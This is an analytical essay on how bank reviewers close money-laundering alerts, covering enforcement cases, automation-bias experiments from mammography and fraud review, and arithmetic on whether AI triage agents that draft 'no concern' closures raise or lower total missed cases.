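Later research in Italy is more favorable to putting pressure on banks. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports, so the banks had probably been missing some cases worth reporting.

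dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, examined the years after 2009, when Italy began to rely more on banks' own assessment of risk. They concluded that unnecessary reports had probably increased and missed cases had fallen. But they inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, since nobody could count them directly.

All of this research concerns the reports that banks send to the authorities. A first reviewer closes an alert much earlier and for different reasons. The bank pays the fine for an unreported launderer, while the reviewer faces a queue, a deadline and colleagues who may reject an escalation. Takáts analyzes a conflict of interest between the government and the bank, and a similar one can exist between the bank and its reviewers.

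A bank can therefore file too many reports and close too many alerts at the same time. The stricter reviewer from the first section escalates 10 of 100 alerts, of which 3 are true positives. If a nervous investigator files a report on 9 of the 10, at least 6 of those reports are unnecessary. The investigator never sees the other two true positives, which are among the 90 closed alerts.

Fear of fines could also make first reviewers escalate alerts more readily if their managers punish wrong closures more severely than slow work, but probably not if managers mainly count how many alerts each person clears. Evidence of defensive reporting is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers close alerts by default.

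### Two official cases

Two enforcement cases describe in detail how staff handled alerts. Both come from authorities that were investigating failures, so they can't show how common wrong closures are.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange rather than a bank, had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. According to its 2023 settlement with New York's financial regulator (NYDFS, *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc*), it hired over a thousand outside workers to "burn through" the backlog. Coinbase reported in April 2022 that the backlog was gone. It then had an audit firm check samples of the roughly 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed the check.

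The worst contractor failed on 96 percent of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and Coinbase decided to review all the roughly 11,000 alerts this contractor had cleared. It later decided to review about 41,000 alerts from another contractor, who had failed on 73 percent of a sample.

A review can fail a quality check without having missed a true positive. True positives almost certainly made up far less than 96 percent of these alerts, so most of the failures were probably poor reviews of harmless alerts. NYDFS found examples of possible money laundering, drug trafficking and activity related to child sexual abuse material that Coinbase initially overlooked, but it attributed these oversights to the backlog, not to decisions to close particular alerts.

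NYDFS blamed too few compliance staff, training that was inadequate for so many new workers, and weak oversight and quality control. People whose job is to clear a backlog may well close alerts by default, but they don't need months of experience with harmless alerts to start doing so.

The second case shows more clearly how staff can repeatedly dismiss suspicions about one customer. In 2021 the British bank NatWest pleaded guilty to failing to properly monitor Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer. When the firm opened its account in 2011, it expected an annual turnover of about £15 million, and the bank was not supposed to handle any of its cash. Over about five years, the firm deposited around £365 million, including £264 million in cash. *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc*, the judge's sentencing remarks (Cockerill, 2021), describes cash arriving in black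 bin bags, which tore under its weight.

Most of the cash arrived after November 2013. From then until June 2016, NatWest's staff raised 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield, and the bank's software raised 10 alerts. The bank filed no suspicious activity report (SAR) about the firm itself until the police told it about their investigation, after which it filed 13. Anyone who had wrongly closed the early alerts would have waited about two years to learn of the mistake, if they learned of it at all.

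For much of the period, the investigators who closed these cases couldn't open the database in which the firm's relationship manager kept notes, and they didn't ask for the firm's risk rating, which the bank had wrongly lowered. They relied too heavily on the manager's explanations. Cockerill also blamed inexperience, high staff turnover and an emphasis on closing alerts within 30 days, which led many staff to put speed ahead of thoroughness.

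Nineteen investigations between the firm's change of business model and a review in March 2016 led to no SAR about the firm. Even if each investigator had a 68 percent chance of missing a true positive, as in the second section's example, the chance of all 19 missing it independently would be less than one in a thousand. Prosecutors do pick out unusually bad cases, but a shared cause is still more likely than independent mistakes. For example, the investigators may have relied on the same reassuring explanation and lacked the same records.

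Earlier closures may also have contributed. Investigators didn't consider what the previous alerts implied together, and the software learned from each closure, which made further alerts less likely. NatWest later trained its staff to decide independently of earlier decisions not to report, and required them to escalate accounts on which the bank had repeatedly decided not to report. These changes would counter a habit of closing alerts about a familiar customer, which can develop even if true positives are common in the queue as a whole.

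### How to recognize a default habit

A high closure rate could result from correct decisions, an overly strict criterion, or a habit of closing by default. A bank could look for other signs in its records to tell which is the cause.

| What to observe | Correct closing | Closing by default |
|---|---|---|
| Records the reviewer opens before closing | Depend on the alert | Few, whatever the alert |
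| Escalations when true positives become more common | Rise | Hardly change |
| Escalations after the reviewer hears of a miss | Rise mainly for similar files | Rise for all kinds of files, then fall back |
| New alerts about a customer with earlier closures | Closed if the old explanation still fits | Closed even if it doesn't |
| Independent check of closed alerts | Finds few true positives | Finds many |

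The second test separates reviewers who read files from those who don't. Suppose a bank changes its alert rules so that true positives rise from 5 to 20 percent of alerts. The strict reviewer who used to escalate 10 of every 100 alerts would now escalate about 18 without changing their criterion for escalation, because more files contain strong evidence. Someone who escalates 10 in 100 regardless of the evidence would still escalate 10. The test can't show whether a reviewer who reads the files is too strict.

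The third test follows from Hertwig and colleagues' finding that recent events have more influence. If reviewers learn from their latest experiences, they should be more cautious for a while after a missed case comes to light, and less cautious for a while after a run of rejected escalations. A reviewer who has learned a new laundering pattern from the missed case would instead escalate more files that show that pattern.

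Independently rechecking closed alerts is the most direct test, but it requires many files. The reviewer who catches 4 of 5 true positives leaves about 13 in every 1,000 closures, and the stricter one, who catches 3 of 5, leaves about 22. A bank would need to recheck about 3,000 closures from each to tell them apart reliably. A reviewer who closed everything would leave about 50 per 1,000, which a check of a few hundred files should reveal. Testing with seeded cases requires far fewer files because the bank already knows which ones are true positives.

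The checkers should first see only the file the reviewer had, without the reviewer's decision, and then the customer's full records. If they would escalate a closed alert from the original file alone, the reviewer probably overlooked something or demanded too much evidence. If they would escalate it only after seeing the full records, as may be true of some of NatWest's alerts, the reviewer needed better information.

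## Does an AI agent's "no concern" draft make reviewers miss more?

An AI agent can read an alert file before the reviewer does and propose a decision. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that gives investigators a recommendation, a short list of the evidence behind it, a statement of its uncertainty, and any missing evidence that would change the recommendation. For the restaurant in the first section whose cash deposits doubled in the spring, a "no concern" draft might attribute the rise to seasonal trade and add that the bank closed two earlier alerts about the customer. The reviewer then approves or rejects the draft.

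A reviewer is probably more likely to miss a true positive when the agent's draft wrongly says "no concern" than when there is no draft. In most experiments that compared aided and unaided work, people missed more targets when an automated aid had failed to flag them than when they had no aid. Psychologists call this over-reliance or automation bias. But the targets were mostly cancers in medical images, none of these comparisons used bank records, and the size of the effect varied widely.

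### When the screen says "Cancer Absent"

The experiment closest to reviewing with a "no concern" draft is in *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024). In it, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message beside each image showed the verdict of an automated aid, which was right on two thirds of the images with cancer and two thirds of those without. The students knew that the aid would sometimes be wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback on their own answers. They had to confirm each answer, which let them correct any they had entered by mistake.

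| Students | Message if the aid suspected cancer | Message if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, students missed more of the cancers that the aid failed to flag than of those it flagged. Students who saw a message on every image missed cancers more often, and their gap between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider. So when the aid overlooked a cancer, a message that there was probably nothing there did more harm than no message. A bank whose agent comments only on suspicious alerts would resemble the top half of the table, and one whose agent also drafts closures would resemble the bottom half.

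The students required more evidence before reporting a cancer when the aid had not flagged one, especially if a message told them it had not. On average, their ability to distinguish images with cancer from those without (d′) did not reliably differ between flagged and unflagged images. The message therefore seems to have affected how readily students answered "present" more than how well they could recognize a cancer.

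Students who saw either "Cancer Likely" or no message missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which is the opposite of over-reliance. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, since every group saw the same mammograms. The reversal exaggerates the difference in over-reliance between messages on some images and messages on all of them. It can't explain why students missed more cancers when every image had a message, because extra misses in the group with messages on only some images would make the difference in misses smaller.

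The experiment also had no group that worked without an aid, as Patterson and Kunar acknowledge. So it shows that explicit reassurance was worse than silence, but not that either was worse than having no aid.

### Compared with no aid

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had separate groups of 24 people search mammograms, some with an aid that drew a red box around a suspicious area and some without it. Some groups looked for one particular cancer, while others looked for any of eight masses, four of them cancerous. Cancers appeared in 2 percent of the images.

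| Share of cancers missed | No aid | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of cancer | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Cancers among eight masses | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

An image where the aid fails to box a cancer is the closest equivalent to a wrong "no concern" draft. For one kind of cancer, people using the aid missed these unboxed cancers two and a half times as often as people who never had an aid. When cancers were common, the difference shrank to one percentage point (1.7 percent missed compared with 0.7 percent). The aid therefore seemed to do the most harm when cancers were rare.

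The comparison, however, isn't quite fair. People with the aid searched 5,000 rare-target images over five sessions, while those without it searched 1,000. People with the aid also raised more false alarms on images without a box, at 2.0 percent compared with 0.2 percent. Someone who takes the absence of a box as reassurance should raise fewer false alarms, so some of the extra misses may reflect tiredness or carelessness.

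With eight masses to look for, people with the aid missed slightly fewer unmarked cancers than people without it. But they reported a mass in 32 percent of the images that contained neither a mass nor a box, compared with 13 percent for people working unaided. These averages imply that d′, which measures how well people told images with cancers from images without them, was about 1.4 with the aid and 2.0 without it. People with the aid avoided extra misses only by answering "present" more often. A bank reviewer with a long queue can't easily compensate by flagging more alerts.

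*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) compared each person's performance with and without an aid. According to *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 30 students searched for the letter T in images that loosely resembled mammograms, and each did so at target prevalences of 50 and 10 percent. They were more likely to miss a target that the aid had failed to mark than one they searched for unaided, and this increase in misses was larger at 10 percent. Drew and colleagues suggest that people who expect the aid to mark targets demand more evidence for anything it leaves unmarked. The increase disappeared in another experiment, in which the aid showed its result only after the student had selected something suspicious.

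### Professional readers

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, found a similar pattern among professional mammogram readers. Twenty readers at British screening centers judged 60 cases with a computer aid, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases had cancer. The researchers deliberately chose cancers that the aid often missed, so it correctly marked only 10 of the 30.

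| Share of decisions to recall women with cancer | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Aid marked only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Aid marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers recalled 54 percent of the unmarked cancers without the aid and 33 percent with it, so difficult cases don't explain the gap. The high prevalence doesn't explain it either, because it was the same for both groups.

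Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the groups at random, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The unaided readers did better even on cancers that the aid marked correctly, where the aid should have helped the other group. That 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, only about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers could be due to the aid. However, the aided readers were not obviously less qualified, since more of them were radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19).

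When the aid marked nothing, readers using it also recalled fewer healthy women, 6 percent compared with 12 percent for readers without it. Together with the recall rates for cancer, this implies that the criterion, c, rose from about 0.6 to 1.2, while d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.7. As in the student experiment, the main change was that people required more evidence.

The aided readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30 percent of the cancers. Nobody told them it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful. Bank reviewers could likewise fail to notice if an agent that handles familiar alerts well starts missing cases that follow a new laundering pattern.

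### Not looking, or explaining away

A draft could lead a reviewer to skip records it doesn't mention, or to see something odd in them and accept that it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues thought both had happened in their study. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, while others may have noticed an abnormality but decided it was benign because the software had not marked it.

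There is some evidence for each. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image when they knew an aid would check it afterwards. There is a hint of reinterpretation in the 2017 experiments. When people found a cancer, they called it cancerous 74 percent of the time if there was no box, but only 60 percent if the box was elsewhere.

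Whether the aid mainly finds targets or helps people judge them may also matter. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* reports earlier experiments by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe in which an aid clearly increased misses of unmarked targets only when its main role was finding targets. A "no concern" draft usually does both, since it selects the transactions worth mentioning and interprets them. A reviewer who reads only those transactions could agree with the whole draft and still miss a suspicious transfer it left out.

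### How much reliance is sensible?

Even people who used the aid perfectly would rely on it to some extent. In Patterson and Kunar's experiment, 20 of the 110 flagged images contained a cancer (18 percent), compared with 10 of the 190 unflagged ones (5 percent). A student who demanded the same evidence for flagged and unflagged images would have ignored useful information. A difference in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers therefore does not by itself show that people trusted the aid too much.

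The formula for β from the second section suggests how much a reviewer should rely on a draft. Suppose an agent writes "no concern" for 80 percent of harmless alerts and 20 percent of true positives. A "no concern" draft is then four times as likely for a harmless alert as for a true positive, so the reviewer should require four times as much evidence before escalating.

Take the reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 and a criterion of 0, who misses 20 percent of true positives unaided. After a "no concern" draft, β rises from 1 to 4, and

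c = ln(4) / 1.68 ≈ 0.82

Since c − d′/2 is now about −0.02, the earlier formula implies that the reviewer should miss about 49 percent of the true positives that the agent wrongly calls harmless. If the agent instead writes "no concern" for 95 percent of harmless alerts and only 5 percent of true positives, β rises to 19 and the reviewer should miss about 82 percent of the true positives with a "no concern" draft.

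As the agent improves, a sensible reviewer will approve a larger share of its rare mistakes. The bank may still be better off overall, depending on what happens to the rest of the queue. The calculation also assumes that the agent and the reviewer make independent mistakes. If both misjudge the same clean-looking files, the draft adds less information and the reviewer should defer to it less, but the reviewer would have missed many of these true positives even without the draft.

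The reviewer in this calculation still reads every file carefully, but one who trusts the drafts may stop checking them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when skipping the check makes sense. In its example, fully checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs are wrong (27/600).

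Wrong "no concern" drafts can easily be rarer than that. If 5 of 100 alerts are true positives, the 80 percent agent writes 77 "no concern" drafts, of which one is wrong. At ten minutes per file, checking all 77 takes nearly 13 hours, even if the check is certain to find the mistake. A bank might be willing to spend that time to catch a launderer, but a reviewer with a daily quota has much less reason to do so.

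### Wrong advice from newer systems

Recent experiments have also found that wrong advice strongly affects experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

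Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These gaps overstate the harm of bad suggestions because they also include the benefit of good ones. Also, not every wrong rating is a missed cancer. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

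Other studies found that people resist wrong advice quite well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25. The 560 assessments include those with correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

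*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. One group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the other in 3.9 percent, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This analysis covered only easier trials, in which people could see the right answer themselves. The study tested only whether people accepted false information, not whether they missed something the AI failed to mention.

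In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A reviewer who opens an alert with a draft already attached has no earlier judgment to defend, so the low rates may not apply there.

Professional experience may protect reviewers somewhat from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four tested experts on a task from their own field. Many of the other nine used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer, for example to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Still, the mammogram readers in the studies by Alberdi and Dratsch were experts at a familiar task, and the wrong output affected them considerably.

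### Fraud analysts and a risk score

Tests with fraud analysts are much closer to banking, although a fraud analyst judges a payment rather than a customer's history. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compared analysts' decisions when they saw only the transaction data, the data and a model's risk score, or the data, the score and an explanation of the score. When analysts saw the data and the score, they decided about 25 percent faster but less accurately than with the data alone.

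| | Data and score | Data, score and LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reviewed | 200 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 59% |
| Fraud missed | 75% | 73% |
| Legitimate transactions judged fraudulent | 20% | 10% |
| Average time | 45 seconds | 50 seconds |

LIME is a method that estimates which features of a case most influenced a model's output. Adding its explanations halved the false alarms but hardly changed the share of fraud that analysts missed. If the same held for alert reviewers, explanations would save investigators time but wouldn't help them catch many more launderers.

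The transactions were unusually hard to judge because their scores were near the model's decision threshold. About half were fraudulent, unlike in an ordinary queue. A follow-up study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), used a more realistic share of fraud. In that study, the score improved accuracy, and adding explanations made no further difference. Analysts were again fastest with the score alone.

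The follow-up weakens the earlier evidence that a score makes analysts worse overall, but it doesn't show that wrong scores don't mislead them. Analysts can miss more of the frauds that the model rates as low risk and still be more accurate overall if they do better on the other cases. A "no concern" draft also differs from a risk score because it already contains a decision, while a score leaves the decision to the analyst.

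### A verdict or a written rationale?

It isn't clear whether a fluent paragraph is more persuasive than a one-word verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar gap in research on physicians, where studies have mostly examined whether a model's diagnosis was correct rather than how its explanation affects the physician's decision.

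*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can make people rely more on AI, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that the effect of a draft depends on the kind of mistake it contains. A reviewer can check a claim that deposits match the turnover in the customer's profile by comparing the two numbers. But if the draft leaves out a series of transfers to a high-risk country, the reviewer can discover this only by going through the transactions, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

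People don't reliably catch either omissions or false statements in AI drafts. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that omissions were no harder to catch than false statements, and that physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each.

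This is the closest evidence on approving AI-written text, and the errors were not even rare, appearing in more than one reply in five. But the study had no comparison group writing replies without a draft, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made on their own. Editing a reply is also a different task from deciding whether someone is hiding a crime.

Unlike a one-word verdict, a written rationale also gives the reviewer the reasonable explanation that US examiners look for. The reviewer no longer has to think of an innocent explanation, and so loses a chance to notice how weak it is. An agent could reassure reviewers about every alert in the queue, much as Fowler Oldfield's relationship manager reassured NatWest's investigators.

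The draft also makes closing an alert easier than escalating it. The reviewer may only have to click to approve the draft, but to reject it they must work out what is wrong and write their own reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

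Three analysts at OCBC told Zhang and colleagues that machine-written narratives made alerts less demanding to review and drew their attention to warning signs they might not have checked. Those narratives explained why a customer looked risky, so an analyst who relied on them would look harder for evidence of crime. An analyst who relied on a "no concern" narrative might stop looking for it. The bank's good experience with risk narratives is therefore weak evidence of how "no concern" narratives would affect reviewers.

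More cautious wording may not solve the problem. In Patterson and Kunar's experiment, students over-relied on the message "Cancer Present" more than on "Cancer Likely", but the definite message also made them better at distinguishing images with cancer from those without. Warnings about the aid have had mixed results too. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a mild warning had little effect. A strong warning with an instruction to ignore the aid reduced misses after wrong marks when half of the images contained a mass. When only a tenth did, the same warning reduced false alarms but not misses. A standard caution on every "no concern" draft is therefore unlikely to help reviewers catch many more rare true positives.

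## What happens to total misses when an agent sorts the alerts first?

An agent may sometimes mislead reviewers with a wrong "no concern" draft, but it also flags alerts that deserve a closer look, and reviewers may handle those better than they would in an unsorted queue. Total misses fall only if this gain exceeds the loss from true positives that the agent wrongly clears. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers when AI sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas. For bank alerts, vendors and banks mostly report how much time agents save. The few tests of accuracy suggest that many agents would clear too many true positives for total misses to fall.

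### One queue becomes two

In a made-up example, 500 of 10,000 alerts are true positives. An agent flags 90 percent of the true positives and writes "no concern" for 80 percent of the harmless alerts.

| | Harmless alerts | True positives | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole queue | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| "No concern" pile | 7,600 | 50 | 7,650 | 0.65% |
| Flagged pile | 1,900 | 450 | 2,350 | 19% |

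Suppose reviewers working without the agent miss 30 percent of true positives, or 150. With the agent, they approve every "no concern" draft unread, so they miss all 50 true positives among those alerts. Their total misses are those 50 plus any they miss among the flagged alerts.

| | Missed in "no concern" pile | Missed in flagged pile | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | – | 150 |
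| Reviewers miss 15% of flagged true positives | 50 | 68 | 118 |
| Reviewers miss 22% | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Reviewers miss 30% | 50 | 135 | 185 |

The bank now investigates a true positive only if the agent flags it and a reviewer then escalates it. This extra step can't reduce misses by itself, so the agent helps only if reviewers miss a smaller share of the true positives in flagged alerts than they did in the whole queue. If they still miss 30 percent, even an agent that flags 99 percent of true positives would leave about 154 misses, slightly more than without the agent.

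In general, if the agent flags a share a of the true positives and reviewers miss a share m of those, then

share missed = 1 − a × (1 − m)

If the reviewer misses 15 percent of the true positives the agent flags (m), the total miss rate equals the unaided 30 percent when the agent flags about 82 percent of all true positives (a = 0.70/0.85). If the agent flags fewer, total misses increase. The agent must flag a larger share when the reviewer is better. The reviewer in the first section misses 20 percent unaided. If sorting halved that rate on flagged alerts, the agent would have to flag 89 percent of true positives (0.80/0.90) to keep total misses from rising.

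Sorting also saves time. At ten minutes per file, reading only the flagged files takes about 390 hours, compared with 1,670 for the whole queue. A bank might accept a few more misses in return, or let reviewers spend some of the saved time reading the flagged files more carefully.

Reviewers could also use the time to read the "no concern" pile, but they would find few true positives. Only one file in 153 in the pile is a true positive, and a harmless alert is eight times as likely as a true positive to get a "no concern" draft. With the d′ of 1.68 from the earlier examples, a reviewer who weighed the draft correctly would catch about 12 of the 50 true positives in the pile, and would need more than 100 hours of review for each one caught.

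### Would reviewers do better on flagged alerts?

The 15 percent figure is an assumption, but we can check whether it is reasonable. The agent flags 90 percent of true positives and 20 percent of harmless alerts, so a flag multiplies the odds that an alert is a true positive by 4.5. A reviewer should therefore escalate a flagged alert on weaker evidence. With a d′ of 1.68, a reviewer who misses 30 percent of true positives unaided and fully adjusts for the flag would miss only about 8 percent of flagged true positives. A reviewer who makes a little over half of that adjustment would miss about 15 percent.

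This more lenient reviewer would escalate 26 percent of the harmless flagged alerts, compared with 12 percent of harmless alerts before. But false alarms would still fall from about 1,180 to 490 because the flagged pile is small.

Laboratory results suggest a smaller improvement. In the tool search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate fell from 30 to 16 percent when prevalence rose tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent. Prevalence in the flagged pile is only about four times that in the whole queue. If the miss rate falls with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the Airport Scanner game, reviewers would miss about 22 percent of flagged true positives. Total misses would then be almost exactly 150, the same as without the agent.

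The true figure could be higher or lower than this estimate. The volunteers had feedback that reviewers lack, which may have made them react more strongly to prevalence. But reviewers would know from the flag that true positives are more common in the flagged pile, without having to learn it from experience.

### When the agent and the reviewer miss the same cases

The total of 185 is based on the assumption that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. Approving the drafts adds no misses if the 50 true positives that the agent clears are all among the 150 that the reviewer would have missed anyway, but it adds 50 if they are all among the 350 that the reviewer would have caught.

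| The agent's 50 misses are cases the reviewer would | All miss | Miss at the usual rate | All catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total missed if reviewers do no better on flagged alerts | 150 | 185 | 200 |
| Total missed if they halve their misses on flagged alerts | 100 | 118 | 125 |
| Agent's misses they would catch by judging the "no concern" pile as if unaided | 0 | 35 | 50 |

When the agent and the reviewer miss the same cases, the agent does less harm, but a human check of its drafts is also less useful. Some overlap is likely because both read the same file. A bank that tests an agent against its reviewers' past decisions wouldn't notice the shared misses, because it would count them as correct closures.

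*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* measures such overlap in mammography by comparing two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. In the newer version, the share rose to 94 percent for the cancers readers had found but stayed at about 45 percent for interval cancers. The update therefore mainly improved the scores of cancers that people already caught.

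Many interval cancers were not clearly visible at screening, so the low figure doesn't mean that readers and the program overlooked the same visible signs. Only about 20 to 30 percent show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). The 45 percent is also far above chance, because the program gives its top score to only about a tenth of all mammograms. The program could therefore draw attention to some cancers that readers miss.

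### How accurate are agents on money-laundering alerts?

The most recent test, described in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026), had discouraging results. Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, released the benchmark in December 2026. Fourteen leading models investigated 79 first-line alerts, the kind a first reviewer would handle. Their decisions matched those of human analysts 65 percent of the time. To pass a case, a model had to match the analysts' decision and write an accurate record that the bank could defend, and only 28 percent of attempts passed. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 percent of cases.

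The agent in the example is much better than this. It correctly sorts about 90 percent of true positives and 80 percent of harmless alerts, so its overall accuracy would be between 80 and 90 percent for any mix of the two. It also leans toward caution, since it wrongly flags about 20 percent of harmless alerts but wrongly clears only about 10 percent of true positives. By contrast, eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity.

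However, agreement with analysts is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If an analyst wrongly closed a case and the model escalated it, the test would count the model's decision as an error. In the experiment by Ogbeide and colleagues, experienced bank staff couldn't tell which cases had led to convictions, which is a reason to doubt that analysts are always right. The 79 cases may also be harder than an ordinary queue. Bretton also has a commercial interest, because banks have more reason to buy specialist products if general-purpose models perform poorly on their own.

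For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of wrong decisions came from poor judgment rather than wrong data. A model could find the warning signs and still conclude that nothing was wrong. A reviewer may be able to catch such a mistake from the evidence in the draft, but only by weighing that evidence independently of the model's conclusion.

Models did worst on complex cases, passing an average of 13 percent of those with ten or more counterparties. All 14 models failed the same 24 cases, so asking a second model to check the first may not help much where it is most needed. However, some of those failures could be due to an inadequate record rather than a wrong decision.

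*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reports how many suspicious alerts different systems caught, so its results are easier to compare with the example. Its main data set contains 20,000 artificial alerts, generated by a statistical model that researchers had fitted to confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. A language model working alone recommended escalating 60 percent of the suspicious alerts. The full system first retrieves relevant records and bank policies, then tests whether its recommendation changes sensibly when a key fact changes. It caught 75 percent, and a simple threshold rule caught 78 percent.

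If these systems flagged the same shares of the 500 true positives in the example, and reviewers missed 15 percent of those, the totals would be as follows.

| System | True positives flagged | Missed by the system | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without an agent | – | – | 150 |
| Agent in the example | 90% | 50 | 118 |
| Threshold rule | 78% | 110 | 169 |
| Full language-model system | 75% | 125 | 181 |
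| Language model alone | 60% | 200 | 245 |

None of the tested systems reaches the 82 percent needed to break even. The study still ranks the full system first because that system raises far fewer false alarms. In the test, 53 percent of the alerts it escalated were suspicious, compared with 18 percent of those the threshold rule escalated. The ranking relies partly on the F1 score, which weights catching suspicious alerts and avoiding false alarms equally. A bank that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm might prefer the rule.

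The 75 percent figure applies to only one setting of the language-model system. A bank could make the system more cautious, so that it flags more true positives along with more harmless alerts. The system can also recommend monitoring a customer, so it may not have dismissed all of the other 25 percent. Artificial alerts may be easier or harder to judge than real ones.

The study also shows that a well-documented draft can be wrong. In the full system's output, 98 percent of citations pointed to records it had retrieved, compared with 62 percent for the language model alone. Yet the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. A reviewer who checked only that the cited records exist would probably approve most of its wrong closures.

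A vendor's test on real alerts gave much better results. Hawk's *Agentic AI for AML Investigations* compares the company's agent with past decisions by analysts at Alviere, a payments firm. Over three months of alerts, the agent escalated every alert that analysts had confirmed as a true positive and recommended closing 98 percent of those they had judged false positives. It also found 13 risks that the analysts had missed. One was an account that looked clean by itself but dealt with a counterparty that sent money back and forth within the same second.

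The 13 additional cases suggest that the agent and the analysts don't always make the same mistakes. But a perfect score on confirmed true positives means little unless we know how many there were. An agent that misses a quarter of true positives would have about a 6 percent chance of catching ten out of ten. The test also can't detect true positives that both the agent and the analysts missed.

### What banks use agents for

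First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents mainly to save its investigators research time. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the vendor Verafin, describes one agent that helps with closer checks on high-risk customers and another for sanctions alerts. Verafin says the two agents halved the time spent on this work. David Dawson, who runs the bank's anti-money-laundering program, said that investigators who gathered information by hand started from different points, which could make their work less effective.

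Sanctions alerts often depend on whether a customer is the same person as someone on an official list, so they can be easier to settle than money-laundering alerts, which require a judgment about suspicion. FNBO uses agents for both. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports that the bank says the agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. Faster research is valuable, but this figure doesn't show whether investigators now miss more or fewer true positives.

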